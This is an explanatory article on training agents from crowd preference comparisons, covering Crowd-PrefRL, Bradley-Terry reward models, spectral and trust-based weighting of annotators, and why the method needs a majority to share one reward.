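# Training an agent by alternating reward learning and policy learning on crowd preferences, and the assumption that most users share one reward

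## How an agent learns from a crowd's comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by asking people which of two examples of its behaviour they prefer. A program fits a numerical reward to the answers, the agent practises until it scores well on that reward, and people then compare examples of the new behaviour. For language models, this approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most versions treat the answers as if one person had given them. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) describes a version for a crowd of users who all answer the same questions, make mistakes at unknown rates and may not all want the same thing. The procedure assumes that most of these users judge by one underlying reward.

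### A robot that has to learn to walk

Suppose the agent is a simulated two-legged robot that cannot yet walk. Many times a second, it receives a description of its situation, such as the angles of its joints, and responds with an action, which is a set of forces on those joints. The rule that picks the action is called the policy. In practice, the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting the numbers inside it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the simulation also returns a reward after every action, a number that rates what just happened, and a training algorithm changes the policy to raise the total reward.

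Someone has to write that reward first. For walking, rewarding forward speed and staying upright works fairly well, but many movements are far easier to recognise than to put into a formula. In OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017), three researchers describe spending two hours writing a reward for a robot's backflip. Their formula combined backward rotation with height, joint activity and backward sliding. The robot flipped, but less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to give. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the research paper behind the post, that they gave the backflip comparisons themselves. The example illustrates the problem well, but it tells us little about crowds because the comparisons came from the people who built the method.

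To get a comparison, the system cuts two short stretches out of the robot's recorded behaviour and shows them to a user as video clips. Each stretch is a segment; in the 2017 robot experiments a segment lasted about a second and a half. The pair is a query, and the user answers it by picking the clip in which the robot did better. (Christiano and colleagues also let people answer "tie" or "can't tell". Chhan and colleagues allow only the two choices, and record them as +1 and −1.)

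Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare segments rather than score them, because people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested both methods with simulated answers from a program that had access to the true reward and gave either the better segment or a segment's exact total reward. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that totals were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

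The backflip took about 70 hours of simulated practice, so it would be impractical for a person to grade the robot live. Instead, a program can learn a reward from a few hundred human answers and use it to grade every moment of practice, including the vast majority that no human watches.

### From answers to a reward

The learned function that does this grading is the reward model. It assigns a number to each step of behaviour, yet users only ever answer about whole segments, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. Write R(A) for the reward model's numbers summed over all the steps of segment A, and R(B) for the same sum over B. The probability that a user prefers A is then

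P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Suppose the robot takes a clean stride in A, for a total reward of 1.7, and stumbles a little in B, for a total of 1.2. The difference is 0.5. Since exp(−0.5) is about 0.61, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/1.61, or about 0.62. Of a hundred answers, the model predicts about 62 for the stride and 38 for the stumble. A difference of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, using the gap between two players' points to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

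The predictions depend only on the difference between the two total rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing. This is why comparisons can identify differences in reward but never its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model can rank the stride above the stumble and estimate by how much, but the data cannot show whether either is good walking.

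The formula also implies that people make many mistakes when two segments are nearly equal and almost none when one is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought people would make more mistakes than this on easy pairs, because they misclick and lose concentration. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random. This changes the 0.62 above to 0.61 and limits the probability to 0.95, however much better one segment is.

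Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make users' actual answers as probable as possible. One answer doesn't show which steps in a clip made the user prefer it, but over hundreds of queries, the steps that appear often in preferred clips get higher rewards.

### Two steps that alternate

Once a reward model has been trained, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use it to train the policy. But this first reward model is based only on comparisons of an untrained policy's behaviour. An untrained walking robot mostly falls over, so early answers compare one way of falling with another and give almost no information about whether a long stride is better than a quick shuffle. Once the robot can stay on its feet, users need to compare examples of its new behaviour.

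Chhan and colleagues train the robot in rounds, each with two steps. In the reward-learning step, users answer a batch of queries about recent behaviour, a program combines their answers to each query into one aggregate label, and the reward model is refitted to all the labels so far. In the policy-learning step, the robot practises and the training algorithm uses the current reward model to improve the robot's policy.

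This form of the loop comes from Christiano and colleagues (2017), who built on earlier, smaller attempts. Akrour and colleagues had learned from preferences over whole runs of behaviour, in problems simple enough for hand-picked features. Wilson and colleagues had used short segments, but with simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep neural networks with real human raters, and split the work into three processes. The policy acts and improves against the current reward model, the system picks pairs of segments and sends them to a human, and the reward model is refitted to the comparisons collected so far. Because these processes run at the same time, the robot keeps practising while people are still answering. When the researchers collected all the labels at the start, the agents sometimes learned bizarre behaviour.

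Christiano and colleagues describe an agent that should satisfy the preferences of "a human overseer", but contractors supplied most of the human labels for the benchmark tasks, at three to five seconds a query, and the training procedure ignored which contractor gave each answer. This worked well for the robot tasks, where human answers ranged from half as efficient as perfect simulated ones to equally efficient, and did better on one task. On most of the Atari games, human answers did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. One explanation the researchers offer is that contractors labelling the same run were inconsistent with one another.

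The contractors had written instructions. For the walking robot, they were to prefer the clip in which the centre of the body moved further to the right and, if the two were roughly tied, the one in which it was higher. These instructions nearly spelled out the reward, so everyone who followed them was judging by the same one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a loop built for one overseer can run on answers from several people who have been told what to look for, but much weaker evidence about people who haven't.

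### The shared-reward assumption

Lin and Brown (2026) observe in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that most RLHF methods still assume that every comparison comes from users with the same values and goals. Chhan and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that a majority of the crowd, "e.g. at least 51%", gives feedback according to a shared understanding of what the agent should do.

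In their formal statement, M users each answer every query in a list with +1 or −1, where a query is a pair of segments. They assume a ground-truth reward function r, which the training algorithm has no access to. The correct answer to a query is the segment with the higher total reward under r. A majority of users report the correct answers with some noise, and the rest may include one or more minority groups who answer by some other reward. The task is to recover the correct answers from the users' answers alone, without knowing in advance who belongs to which group, how expert anyone is or how often anyone makes mistakes.

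An answer is "correct" here if it agrees with the majority's reward, so a careful user with a different aim will count as wrong whenever the two rewards disagree. The 51% is a share of users, not of correct answers. If 51 of 100 users each answer once and err a fifth of the time, those 51 give only about 41 correct answers.

The assumption also supposes that what the majority wants can be written as a single function that adds up over the steps of a segment. This is plausible for a walking robot but less obviously so for something like a good conversation. Lin and Brown make a weaker assumption by splitting each user's reward into a personal part and a part that everybody shares, such as a heavy penalty for unsafe actions. Users can then have different destinations and still agree about what to avoid.

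Chhan and colleagues simulated all the users in their experiments. In the walking tasks, they generated every user's answers from one known reward and then added errors, so the shared-reward assumption was true by construction. Those tasks can test how well the procedure works when the assumption holds, but not how often it holds among people.

### A user who errs and a user who wants something else

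Some users who give the "wrong" answer to a query want what the majority wants but make a mistake. To simulate such users, Chhan and colleagues varied how sharply each one responds to differences in reward, how much weight each gives to the end of a clip, and how often each picks the wrong clip by accident (up to a fifth of the time). They aimed for error rates of mostly 15% to 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study had measured in humans. If such users err independently, their mistakes tend to cancel out as more of them answer.

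Some users may follow a different reward from the others. In a simulated experiment with a hopping robot, 11 of 15 users preferred whichever segment showed more forward speed, and the other four preferred whichever showed more height. Given a choice between a high hop on the spot and a low bound forwards, those four will consistently pick the hop, and asking them more questions makes the pattern clearer. But a single answer isn't enough to identify them, and the two groups agree on any pair where one segment is both faster and higher.

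Whether it is fair to call the four mistaken depends on why they were asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who label behaviour. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, or have a degree of authority to decide as representatives of the public. The 2017 contractors, with their instruction sheet, fit the first role, where disagreement can be treated as statistical noise. That treatment is harder to justify when the question is what a community prefers, because the spread of opinion is then what needs measuring. For users with authority of their own, Coyne thinks majority rule is a reasonable starting point but needs to be supported by an argument about fairness. The shared-reward assumption is therefore easiest to defend where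 designers have already settled the aim and want help applying it.

People in a real crowd may not share one reward. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares reward-learning methods designed for a single rater on crowd-sourced labels from real people, and none of the methods predicted those labels well. The researchers suspect that the labels mix several distinct sets of preferences, but they did not test that explanation, and careless raters could also produce a poor fit.

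### The same loop in language models

For a language model, the policy is the model itself. A user sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, so a response replaces a segment, and the reward model scores the whole response at once instead of summing over steps. Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model, then raises the probability of responses that score well. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's InstructGPT this way, with about 40 contractors ranking four to nine responses per prompt. They note that the reward and policy steps "can be iterated continuously", though most of their comparisons used responses from models that had not yet been through the policy step. Their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons had only one labeller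 because of cost, so there is little evidence of whether the other 27% was error or a difference in aim. Some later recipes collect no new human answers at this stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes its rewards from an existing open reward model, and therefore relies on whatever that model's builders assumed about their raters.

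## Collecting the crowd's answers and combining them

Each round starts with a batch of queries. The choice of which pairs of segments to include and how many users see each pair affects how much the answers cost and how a program can combine them.

### Which pairs to ask about

An hour of practice contains far more possible pairs than people could compare, and many of them would add nothing new to the reward model's training. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs using an ensemble of three reward models. Each was trained on a different random resample of the comparisons collected so far, so their predictions tended to be similar for familiar behaviour and to differ for unfamiliar behaviour. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three predictions varied most. For example, if the models put the probability that a user prefers A at 0.9, 0.5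 and 0.1, the pair goes to a user. If all three predict 0.5, the pair is not sent, because the models all predict that it is close to a tie.

Choosing queries by how much the models disagree doesn't always work. In tests with simulated answers, Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks this rule led to worse performance than random selection. They call the rule a crude approximation, and would ideally choose queries by the expected value of the information in the answer, which is harder to calculate. The rule may fail because some pairs divide the models only by showing an odd movement that the robot will never repeat, so the answers are of little use. Chhan and colleagues still select their queries by disagreement.

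### Who answers which query

Chhan and colleagues have every user answer every query, so 15 users and 1,000 queries require 15,000 answers. At the 2017 contractors' speed, this would take between 12 and 21 hours of work, versus about an hour if each query went to a single user. Chhan and colleagues list the requirement as a limitation and hope to relax it.

The alternative is to give each user different queries. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) train simulated robots this way, never sending a pair to more than one user. The same 15,000 answers could then cover 15,000 pairs. It isn't obvious which approach is the better use of the money. Repeating a query gives a cleaner label for that pair, while spreading the answers out covers more behaviour, and fitting a reward model already averages out some errors across similar pairs. But only repetition shows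 how often any two users agree on the same question, and the spectral meta-learner (SML), the method that Chhan and colleagues recommend, depends on this information.

A system could choose which user to ask as well as which query to send. Hosseini and colleagues describe an earlier method by Barnett and others that picks the teacher whose answer would be most valuable. The method assumes each teacher's reliability is known, but in the crowd problem nobody knows this at the start.

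### Majority vote

The simplest way to turn several answers into one aggregate label is to count them. If answers are +1 for segment A and −1 for segment B, the majority vote is the sign of their sum. (Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15, so they never had ties.)

Counting works well when users are similar and make mistakes independently. If each of 15 users is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 95% of the time. This falls to 79% if each user is right only 60% of the time. *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Predictions* (Ahsen, Vogel and Stolovitzky, 2018) cites the standard results that a simple majority is the best possible rule when all voters are equally accurate, and that a weighted vote is best when their accuracies differ and are known.

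If a user answers correctly with probability p, the best weight for that user's answers is log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds that the user is right. A user who guesses at random gets a weight of zero, and the weight grows without limit as p approaches 1. But p is unknown. Measuring it directly would require queries with known correct answers, and designers who had many of those would have less need of a crowd.

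### Estimating accuracy without the correct answers

SML gets around this by using the agreement between users. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) introduced it for combining the outputs of computer classifiers or the opinions of advisers. The derivation is easiest to follow if we assume that each of the two possible answers is correct half the time and that a user is equally accurate whichever clip is better. For queries about segments, shuffling which clip appears as A satisfies the first assumption.

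Take user i, who is right with probability pᵢ. Multiply each of this user's answers by the correct answer. The product is +1 when the user is right and −1 when the user is wrong, so its average is

pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) = 2pᵢ − 1.

We call this number the user's edge. It is 0 for someone who guesses, 0.2 for someone who is right 60% of the time, 0.9 for someone who is right 95% of the time, and negative for someone who is usually wrong. We can't calculate it directly because the correct answers are missing.

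Now multiply user i's answer by user j's answer instead. This product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so anyone with the two lists of answers can calculate its average. If the two users make errors independently, the average is

(2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1),

the product of their edges. For example, a 95% user and a 60% user will agree when both are right (57% of the time) or both are wrong (2%). They agree on 59% of queries and disagree on 41%, a difference of 0.18, which is 0.9 × 0.2.

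Under the balanced conditions above, each user's answers average zero, so the average product of two users' answers is their covariance, a standard measure of how much two quantities vary together. Parisi and colleagues prove a more general version for unbalanced questions, in which p is the user's balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on queries where A is correct and their accuracy on queries where B is correct. Someone who always picks the left-hand clip has a balanced accuracy of 50%, and so an edge of zero, even if the left-hand clip is usually better. The imbalance also multiplies every covariance between two different users by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same.

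With M users, the covariances fill a square table of M rows and M columns. Away from the diagonal, each entry is one user's edge times another's. If each diagonal entry were the user's own edge squared, the whole table would be a multiplication table of edges. Multiplying such a table by the list of edges gives back the same list, scaled up by a constant. That is the definition of an eigenvector, and here it is the leading one, the eigenvector with the largest constant. So the leading eigenvector gives each user's edge relative to the others'. SML uses its entries as weights v:

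aggregate label = sign(v₁f₁ + v₂f₂ + … + v_M f_M),

where fᵢ is user i's answer to the query. (The eigenvector leaves open whether all the weights should be multiplied by −1, which makes the shared-reward assumption necessary.)

These weights approximate the ideal ones. When p is near 0.5, log(p / (1 − p)) is close to twice the edge, and doubling everyone's weight doesn't change the result of a vote. SML gives very accurate users too little weight relative to the others. The ideal rule gives a 95%-accurate user 7.3 times the weight of a 60%-accurate one, while SML gives 4.5 times. Five 60% users who all disagree with the 95% user will therefore outvote that user under SML, but it would take eight under the ideal rule. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that SML may do less well than it could when one voter is far better than the rest.

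### One accurate user among four weak ones

Suppose a crowd has five users who answer independently. One is right 95% of the time, and the other four are each right 60% of the time.

When the accurate user is right, a majority vote is right if at least two of the other four users are also right, which happens 82% of the time. When the accurate user is wrong, at least three of the other four must be right, which happens 48% of the time. Overall, the majority is right on 80.4% of queries, so asking only the accurate user would work much better.

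SML's ideal weights are the edges, 0.9 for the accurate user and 0.2 for each of the others. The four weak users' weights add up to only 0.8, so the accurate user decides every query and the aggregate label is right 95% of the time. Parisi and colleagues prove that when all members of a crowd but one are equally accurate and better than chance, as here, a vote weighted by the true edges is never less accurate than a majority vote.

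But this calculation needs diagonal entries of 0.81 for the accurate user and 0.04 for each weak one. In the raw covariance table, every diagonal entry is 1 under the balanced conditions, because each user always agrees with their own answers, errors included. The leading eigenvector of the raw table therefore gives the accurate user only about 1.7 times the weight of a weak user. With those weights, any three weak users can outvote the accurate user and the remaining weak one by 3 to 2.7, so the result is the same as majority vote on every query.

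| Weights used | Accurate user's weight, with each weak user at 1 | Correct aggregate labels |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (majority vote) | 1 | 80.4% |
| Eigenvector of the raw covariance table | 1.7 | 80.4% |
| Eigenvector with the diagonal corrected | 4.5 | 95% |
| Log-odds, with accuracies known | 7.3 | 95% |

The missing diagonal can be recovered from the other entries. For example, the accurate user's covariance with each of two weak users is 0.18, and the weak users' covariance with each other is 0.04. Multiplying the first two covariances and dividing by the third gives 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81, which is the accurate user's edge squared. Parisi and colleagues do this for all users at once. They take logarithms, which turn the products into sums, and find the edges that best fit all the pairs. They then put the squared edges on the diagonal and compute the eigenvector. Three users are just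 enough for the division above, but they leave no spare pairs to average over. Ahsen and colleagues, who extend the method to voters who rank items instead of answering yes or no, set the minimum at four users.

Chhan and colleagues describe their weights as the lead eigenvector of the empirical covariance matrix and mention no correction to the diagonal. Their paper doesn't link to code that would show which version they ran, but the choice probably made little difference to their results. Skipping the correction does the most damage when a crowd is small or its members are mostly weak, because the sum of the squared edges is then small. In the five-user example the sum is 0.97, and Parisi and colleagues' guarantee for the uncorrected version is uninformative unless the sum is above 2. For 15 users with error rates spread evenly between 15% and 40%, the sum is about 3.4, and skipping the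 correction lowers the ratio of the best user's weight to the worst user's only from 3.5 to about 3.1. In Parisi and colleagues' own simulations, with 100 voters, skipping it made the rankings only slightly less accurate.

### Where the estimates can go wrong

A covariance estimated from S queries has a standard error of roughly 1/√S. At 1,000 queries this is about 0.03, so a covariance of 0.18 clearly differs from zero, but one of 0.04 is hard to tell from zero. When Parisi and colleagues estimate the diagonal, they ignore any pair of users whose covariance is less than twice its standard error. In the five-user example, two weak users would need to answer about 2,500 queries for their covariance to reach that threshold. This is a problem for Crowd-PrefRL because it recomputes the weights for each new batch, which may contain far fewer queries.

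If users answer only some of the queries, a program can still compute the covariance between any two users from the queries they both answered. Parisi and colleagues mention this option but think that techniques that fit the multiplication-table structure directly may suit such sparse data better.

A more basic problem is that users may not make their mistakes independently. If several people misjudge a stumble because of the same camera angle, their shared error raises their covariances and therefore their weights. Parisi and colleagues tested SML on 17 real datasets, using 33 machine-learning algorithms as the voters. On some datasets, many algorithms made identical errors, so the independence assumption failed. SML was still at least as good as majority vote as a starting point for more elaborate methods, but because the voters were programs, the tests provide little evidence about how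 often people share mistakes.

Even when careful users never communicate, their errors will be somewhat correlated, because some queries are harder than others. Suppose two users are each right 90% of the time on easy pairs and 60% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of both. Each is right 75% of the time overall, an edge of 0.5, so independent errors would give a covariance of 0.25. The actual covariance is 0.34, because both users make more of their errors on the hard pairs. If difficulty shrinks everyone's edge in the same proportion, every covariance grows by the same factor and the relative weights stay the same. If one user is unusually good at the hard pairs, the weights can be wrong. Parisi and colleagues leave difficulty to future work. They add that questions on which everyone agrees and questions on which everyone guesses are both useless for ranking voters, so the choice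 of queries affects how well a program can judge the users as well as learn the reward.

### Estimating error rates and answers together

An older approach, from Dawid and Skene (1979), starts with a guess at the correct answers, usually the majority vote, and estimates each user's error rates by comparing their answers with that guess. It then improves the guess by taking a vote weighted by those error rates, and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. This is a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard technique for fitting a model when some data are missing.

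The result can depend heavily on the initial guess. In the five-user example, the accurate user agrees with the majority 81% of the time and each weak user does so 70% of the time. Treating the majority's answers as correct therefore underrates the accurate user and overrates the others. The log-odds weights for 81% and 70% have a ratio of about 1.7, which again reproduces majority vote. A version that commits to one answer per query at each pass would stop there, at 80.4% accuracy. The usual version keeps a probability for each answer, so it can move past majority vote, but it may still settle on a poor solution. Parisi and colleagues saw this in simulations where a third of the voters were pursuing their own target. Starting from majority vote, the procedure sometimes ended with low accuracy. Starting from SML's labels was much more reliable, so the two methods work well together.

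Neither method uses the reward model. Each answers the question "which segment did the crowd really prefer?" for one query at a time, and hands over the labels for reward fitting afterwards. Other methods estimate users' reliability and the reward in a single fit. Crowd-BT, an extension of the Bradley–Terry model, is an early example. Hosseini and colleagues give its form for user k as

P(user k picks A) = qₖσ(Δ) + (1 − qₖ)σ(−Δ),

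where Δ is the score of A minus the score of B, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and qₖ is the probability that user k reports the preference the model generates and not its opposite. For a score difference of 0.5, an ordinary Bradley–Terry user picks A 62% of the time. A user with qₖ = 0.9 does so 60% of the time, and one with qₖ = 0.1 does so 40% of the time. Fitting the scores and the q values together can therefore identify people who consistently answer backwards and make use of their answers.

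Crowd-BT gives a score to each item in a fixed list. That works for a set of documents, but a robot in training keeps producing new segments, so it needs a function that can score those too. Zhang and Kashima's Deep Crowd-BT learns such a function, for training an agent on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. As Hosseini and colleagues describe it, the method estimates a reliability for each comparison from the user's identity, other users' answers to the same query, and the reward model's current prediction. A user can therefore count as reliable on some comparisons and unreliable on others. However, the method still relies on several people having answered the same query.

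### A trust parameter for each user

Hosseini and colleagues' own method, TriTrust-PBRL, drops that requirement. It gives each user k one number αₖ, the trust parameter, and multiplies the difference in reward by it:

P(user k prefers A to B) = σ(αₖ(R(A) − R(B))).

Setting αₖ = 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. If A's reward is again 0.5 higher than B's, a user with αₖ = 1 prefers A with probability 0.62, and a user with αₖ = −1 prefers A with probability 0.38. A user with αₖ = 0 prefers A with probability 0.5, whatever the segments show. Training fits the reward model and the trust parameters together to make all the users' answers as probable as possible.

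The fitting works by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each number a little in the direction that reduces the error. Write Δ for R(A) − R(B), and let y be 1 if the user picked A and 0 if they picked B. One answer contributes

(σ(αₖΔ) − y) × Δ

to the gradient, and the program moves αₖ the opposite way. Start with αₖ = 0 and Δ = 0.5. If the user picks A, which the current reward model scores higher, the contribution is (0.5 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.25, and trust rises. If the user picks B, the contribution is +0.25, and trust falls.

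Over many answers, trust rises for a user who mostly agrees with the reward model and falls below zero for one who mostly disagrees. For a user who answers at random, the rises and falls cancel out at αₖ = 0. If such a user starts at αₖ = 1, the average contribution is (0.62 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.06, which pulls trust down towards zero.

Trust also determines how each answer changes the reward model. An answer from a user with low trust barely moves it, and an answer from a user with negative trust moves it the opposite way, as if the user had picked the other segment. This is an advantage over methods that only filter out bad data. Someone who is wrong 95% of the time is as informative as someone who is right 95% of the time, once a program knows which is which. (SML can do this as well, because a user with a negative edge gets a negative weight.)

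Hosseini and colleagues needed several adjustments to make the fit stable. Doubling every trust parameter and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged, so they rescale trust so that the largest value is always 1 or −1. All users start with equal trust, so the first steps are an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. They also give low-trust users less influence on the reward model than the formula alone would, so a user with half the maximum trust has about a quarter of the maximum influence. They keep this extra weighting from affecting the trust estimates.

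Simulations of the mechanism used four users, each of whom answered 256 queries that nobody else saw. With three reliable users and one who answered at random, the reliable users' trust averaged about 0.88 and the random user's was close to zero. When the fourth user consistently preferred the worse segment, the reliable users' trust averaged about 0.84 and the fourth user's about −0.84. A fourth user who reversed their answers only a quarter or half of the time had trust near zero or slightly above it, so the method mostly ignored that user's answers instead of inverting them.

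These simulated users were reliable, random or opposed, and a single number describes all three well. It describes users with a different aim less well, such as those who preferred height to speed in the hopping-robot experiment. If such a user agrees with the majority about as often as they disagree, the trust assigned to them will end up near zero, like that of someone who isn't paying attention.

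### How much weighting helped simulated crowds

Chhan and colleagues compared SML with majority vote on crowds of the simulated users described earlier, most of whom had error rates between 15% and 40%. Each user's sensitivity to differences in reward depended on a number β, drawn at random between 0.1 and 10, which multiplies the difference as αₖ does in TriTrust-PBRL. When two segments differ in reward by 0.5, a user with a β of 0.1 picks the better one 51% of the time, and a user with a β of 10 picks it 99% of the time. The users who most favoured the end of a segment gave the first of its 50 steps about 37% as much weight as the last.

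The researchers generated 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 users. They took the queries from a training run of a simulated walking robot in which every label was correct, had each crowd answer them, and counted how often the aggregate labels were wrong. SML made fewer errors than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds. At all three crowd sizes, most of the differences were between 0 and 4 percentage points. The gap was wider when users' error rates varied more, as the theory predicts, since weighting users' answers doesn't help when everyone is equally accurate. SML's labels were also more accurate than the best crowd member's in nearly all cases. Results for the other simulated robots were similar.

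The gain of up to 4 points is smaller than the 15 points in the five-user example because these crowds had no nearly perfect user surrounded by people who were nearly guessing. In a rough calculation for 15 users who err independently at rates spread evenly from 15% to 40%, majority vote is about 98% correct and a vote weighted by the true edges is about 99% correct, so weighting can add little. Chhan and colleagues argue that even small improvements add up over many rounds of training.

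The comparison is a fair test of the arithmetic, but its conditions favour SML. The simulated users shared one reward, and for any given pair of segments they made their random errors independently. People who misunderstood the instructions in the same way would not err independently, and the study had no such users.

### Choosing a method

Majority vote is the sensible choice if users are about equally accurate, or if there are only a few users and a few dozen shared queries. It doesn't require estimating each user's accuracy, so errors in those estimates can't affect the result. If designers have enough queries with known answers to measure each user's accuracy, they can use the log-odds weights directly and skip the harder methods.

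SML makes sense when the same people answer the same set of at least a few hundred queries and probably differ in skill. It needs no settings and very little computation, and it produces ordinary labels that any reward-learning method can use. In a small crowd, the diagonal correction is worth making. If the labels matter enough to justify the extra work, Dawid and Skene's procedure can refine them, starting from SML's answer. But both methods output only the winning side, so votes of 8 to 7 and 15 to 0 produce the same label, even though under the Bradley–Terry model the closeness of the vote is evidence of how far apart the two rewards are.

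A trust parameter is the better option when each query goes to only one user, or when the budget has to cover as much behaviour as possible. It uses every answer separately, which keeps information that would be lost by merging the answers into a single label. But the trust estimates depend on how well users agree with a reward model that is still being trained on their answers. An error in the reward model can therefore distort the trust estimates, which then affect the next version of the reward model.

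## Why the method needs most users to share a reward

A trust parameter measures how well a user agrees with the reward model, and an SML weight measures how well a user agrees with the rest of the crowd. Neither measures agreement with the ground-truth reward. A program can therefore learn the reverse of the true reward, treat reliable users as contrarians, and fit the crowd's answers as well as if it had got both the reward and the users right. The assumption that most users share a reward is meant to rule this out.

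### Two explanations for the same answers

Suppose two of three users prefer a clean stride to a stumble, and the third prefers the stumble. The third user could be wrong, or the stumble could be better and the other two wrong. We would dismiss the second possibility because we know what good walking looks like. A program that has only the users' answers lacks that knowledge, and even a thousand queries won't provide it.

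In SML, the covariance between users i and j is (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1), the product of their edges. If every correct answer were instead the opposite one, a user who was right 95% of the time would be right 5% of the time, and their edge would change from 0.9 to −0.9. The edge of a user who was right 60% of the time would change from 0.2 to −0.2. The covariance between these two users would still be 0.18, because the minus signs cancel. The same is true of every pair, so the covariance table stays the same. Both v and −v are therefore valid leading eigenvectors, and using −v reverses every aggregate label.

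A better statistic wouldn't help. Suppose a user picks A 60% of the time on a set of queries that share the same correct answer. Either A is correct and the user is right 60% of the time, or B is correct and the user is right 40% of the time. The same swap works for every user, so both explanations give every possible set of answers the same probability, as long as A and B are equally likely to be correct (which shuffling the clips ensures). Parisi and colleagues choose the sign by assuming that most voters do better than chance, which the crowd's answers can't confirm.

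Trust parameters have the same problem. The prediction for user k depends only on the product αₖ(R(A) − R(B)), so negating the reward function and every trust parameter leaves all the predictions unchanged. The form of the reward model doesn't prevent this, since reversing the sign of a neural network's final layer turns R into −R. But a policy trained on −R would learn to do whatever the reliable users liked least.

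The ambiguity appears only when a method can invert users' answers. Majority vote and an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit avoid it by giving every user a weight of +1, which amounts to assuming in advance that each user is right more often than wrong.

### What the answers do determine

Hosseini and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the answers settle everything important except the direction. The conditions are that two graphs are each connected, meaning that you can get from any point to any other by following lines. In the first graph, the points are segments, and a line joins two segments if any user with nonzero trust has compared them. In the second, the points are users with nonzero trust, and a line joins two users if they have both compared the same pair of segments and those segments differ in reward.

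Suppose that (R, α) and (R′, α′) are two solutions that give the same probability to every answer. The theorem states that there are then constants a (not zero) and b such that

R′(τ) = aR(τ) + b for every segment τ, and α′ₖ = αₖ / a for every user k.

The constant b has no effect on comparisons. Rescaling trust so that its largest value in magnitude is always 1 or −1 fixes the size of a. Then a can only be 1, which gives the same solution, or −1, which gives the reversed one.

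The proof uses the fact that the logistic function never takes the same value twice. Equal probabilities therefore mean that αₖ(R(A) − R(B)) = α′ₖ(R′(A) − R′(B)), so for each user k, every difference in R′ is the matching difference in R multiplied by αₖ/α′ₖ. Two users who compared the same pair must have the same multiplier, because that pair has only one difference in R and one in R′. The connections between users extend this to the whole crowd, so there is a single multiplier a. Adding up differences along a path from one segment to another then gives the formula for R′.

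An example shows why the users need to be connected. Suppose Ana compares only A with B and prefers A, while Ben compares only B with C and prefers B. Their pairs connect all three segments, but Ana and Ben have no pair in common. If Ana is reliable, C could be worse than B and Ben reliable too, or C could be better than B and Ben a contrarian. Once Ben has answered Ana's query enough times, we know whether they agree, and the only remaining question is whether to reverse everything. (The condition is stronger than it has to be. If Ana had compared A with B and B with C, Ben's answers about A and C would also have been enough.)

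The theorem assumes we know the probability of each answer exactly, which in practice would take unlimited data. Hosseini and colleagues also point out that it doesn't cover their own policy experiments, because no two of their simulated users ever label the same pair. In their tests without a policy, each user even has a separate set of segments, so neither drawing is connected. The reward model connects the users instead. All the answers adjust the same function, so fitting one user's answers changes its predictions for segments that only other users have seen.

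This worked well in the tests without a policy, where the reward model had only 16 parameters. A large neural network could fit different users' segments more independently, and Hosseini and colleagues make no claim about how much of what it learns from one user would carry over to another. Chhan and colleagues have every user answer every query, which connects the users but not the segments. A system that takes short segments from hours of practice will rarely use the same one twice, so most real systems probably depend on the reward model to supply the missing connections.

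### How training picks a direction

Since both directions fit the answers equally well, the starting point of training determines which one the program finds. TriTrust-PBRL starts with a reward of zero for every segment and the same positive trust for every user. It therefore predicts a probability of 0.5 for every query at first, and each answer pushes the reward model equally hard towards the segment that the user picked. If three equally reliable users push one way and one opposed user pushes the other, the reward model moves towards the three. Their trust then rises, the opposed user's trust falls below zero, and the direction becomes increasingly hard to reverse.

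Hosseini and colleagues tested this in their four-user simulations, over 200 runs with different random seeds. An opposed user was as noisy as a reliable one but followed the negative of the ground-truth reward. They counted a run as correct if the learned reward correlated above 0.5 with the true one. They also tried starting from a large random reward instead of zero.

| Simulated crowd | Correct direction, starting from zero reward | Correct direction, starting from a large random reward |
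|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 opposed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 opposed | 0% | 62.5% |

When training started from zero, it followed the larger side in every run, including all 200 in which the larger side was opposed. The direction was still correct every time when the opposed user was weaker or reversed only some answers.

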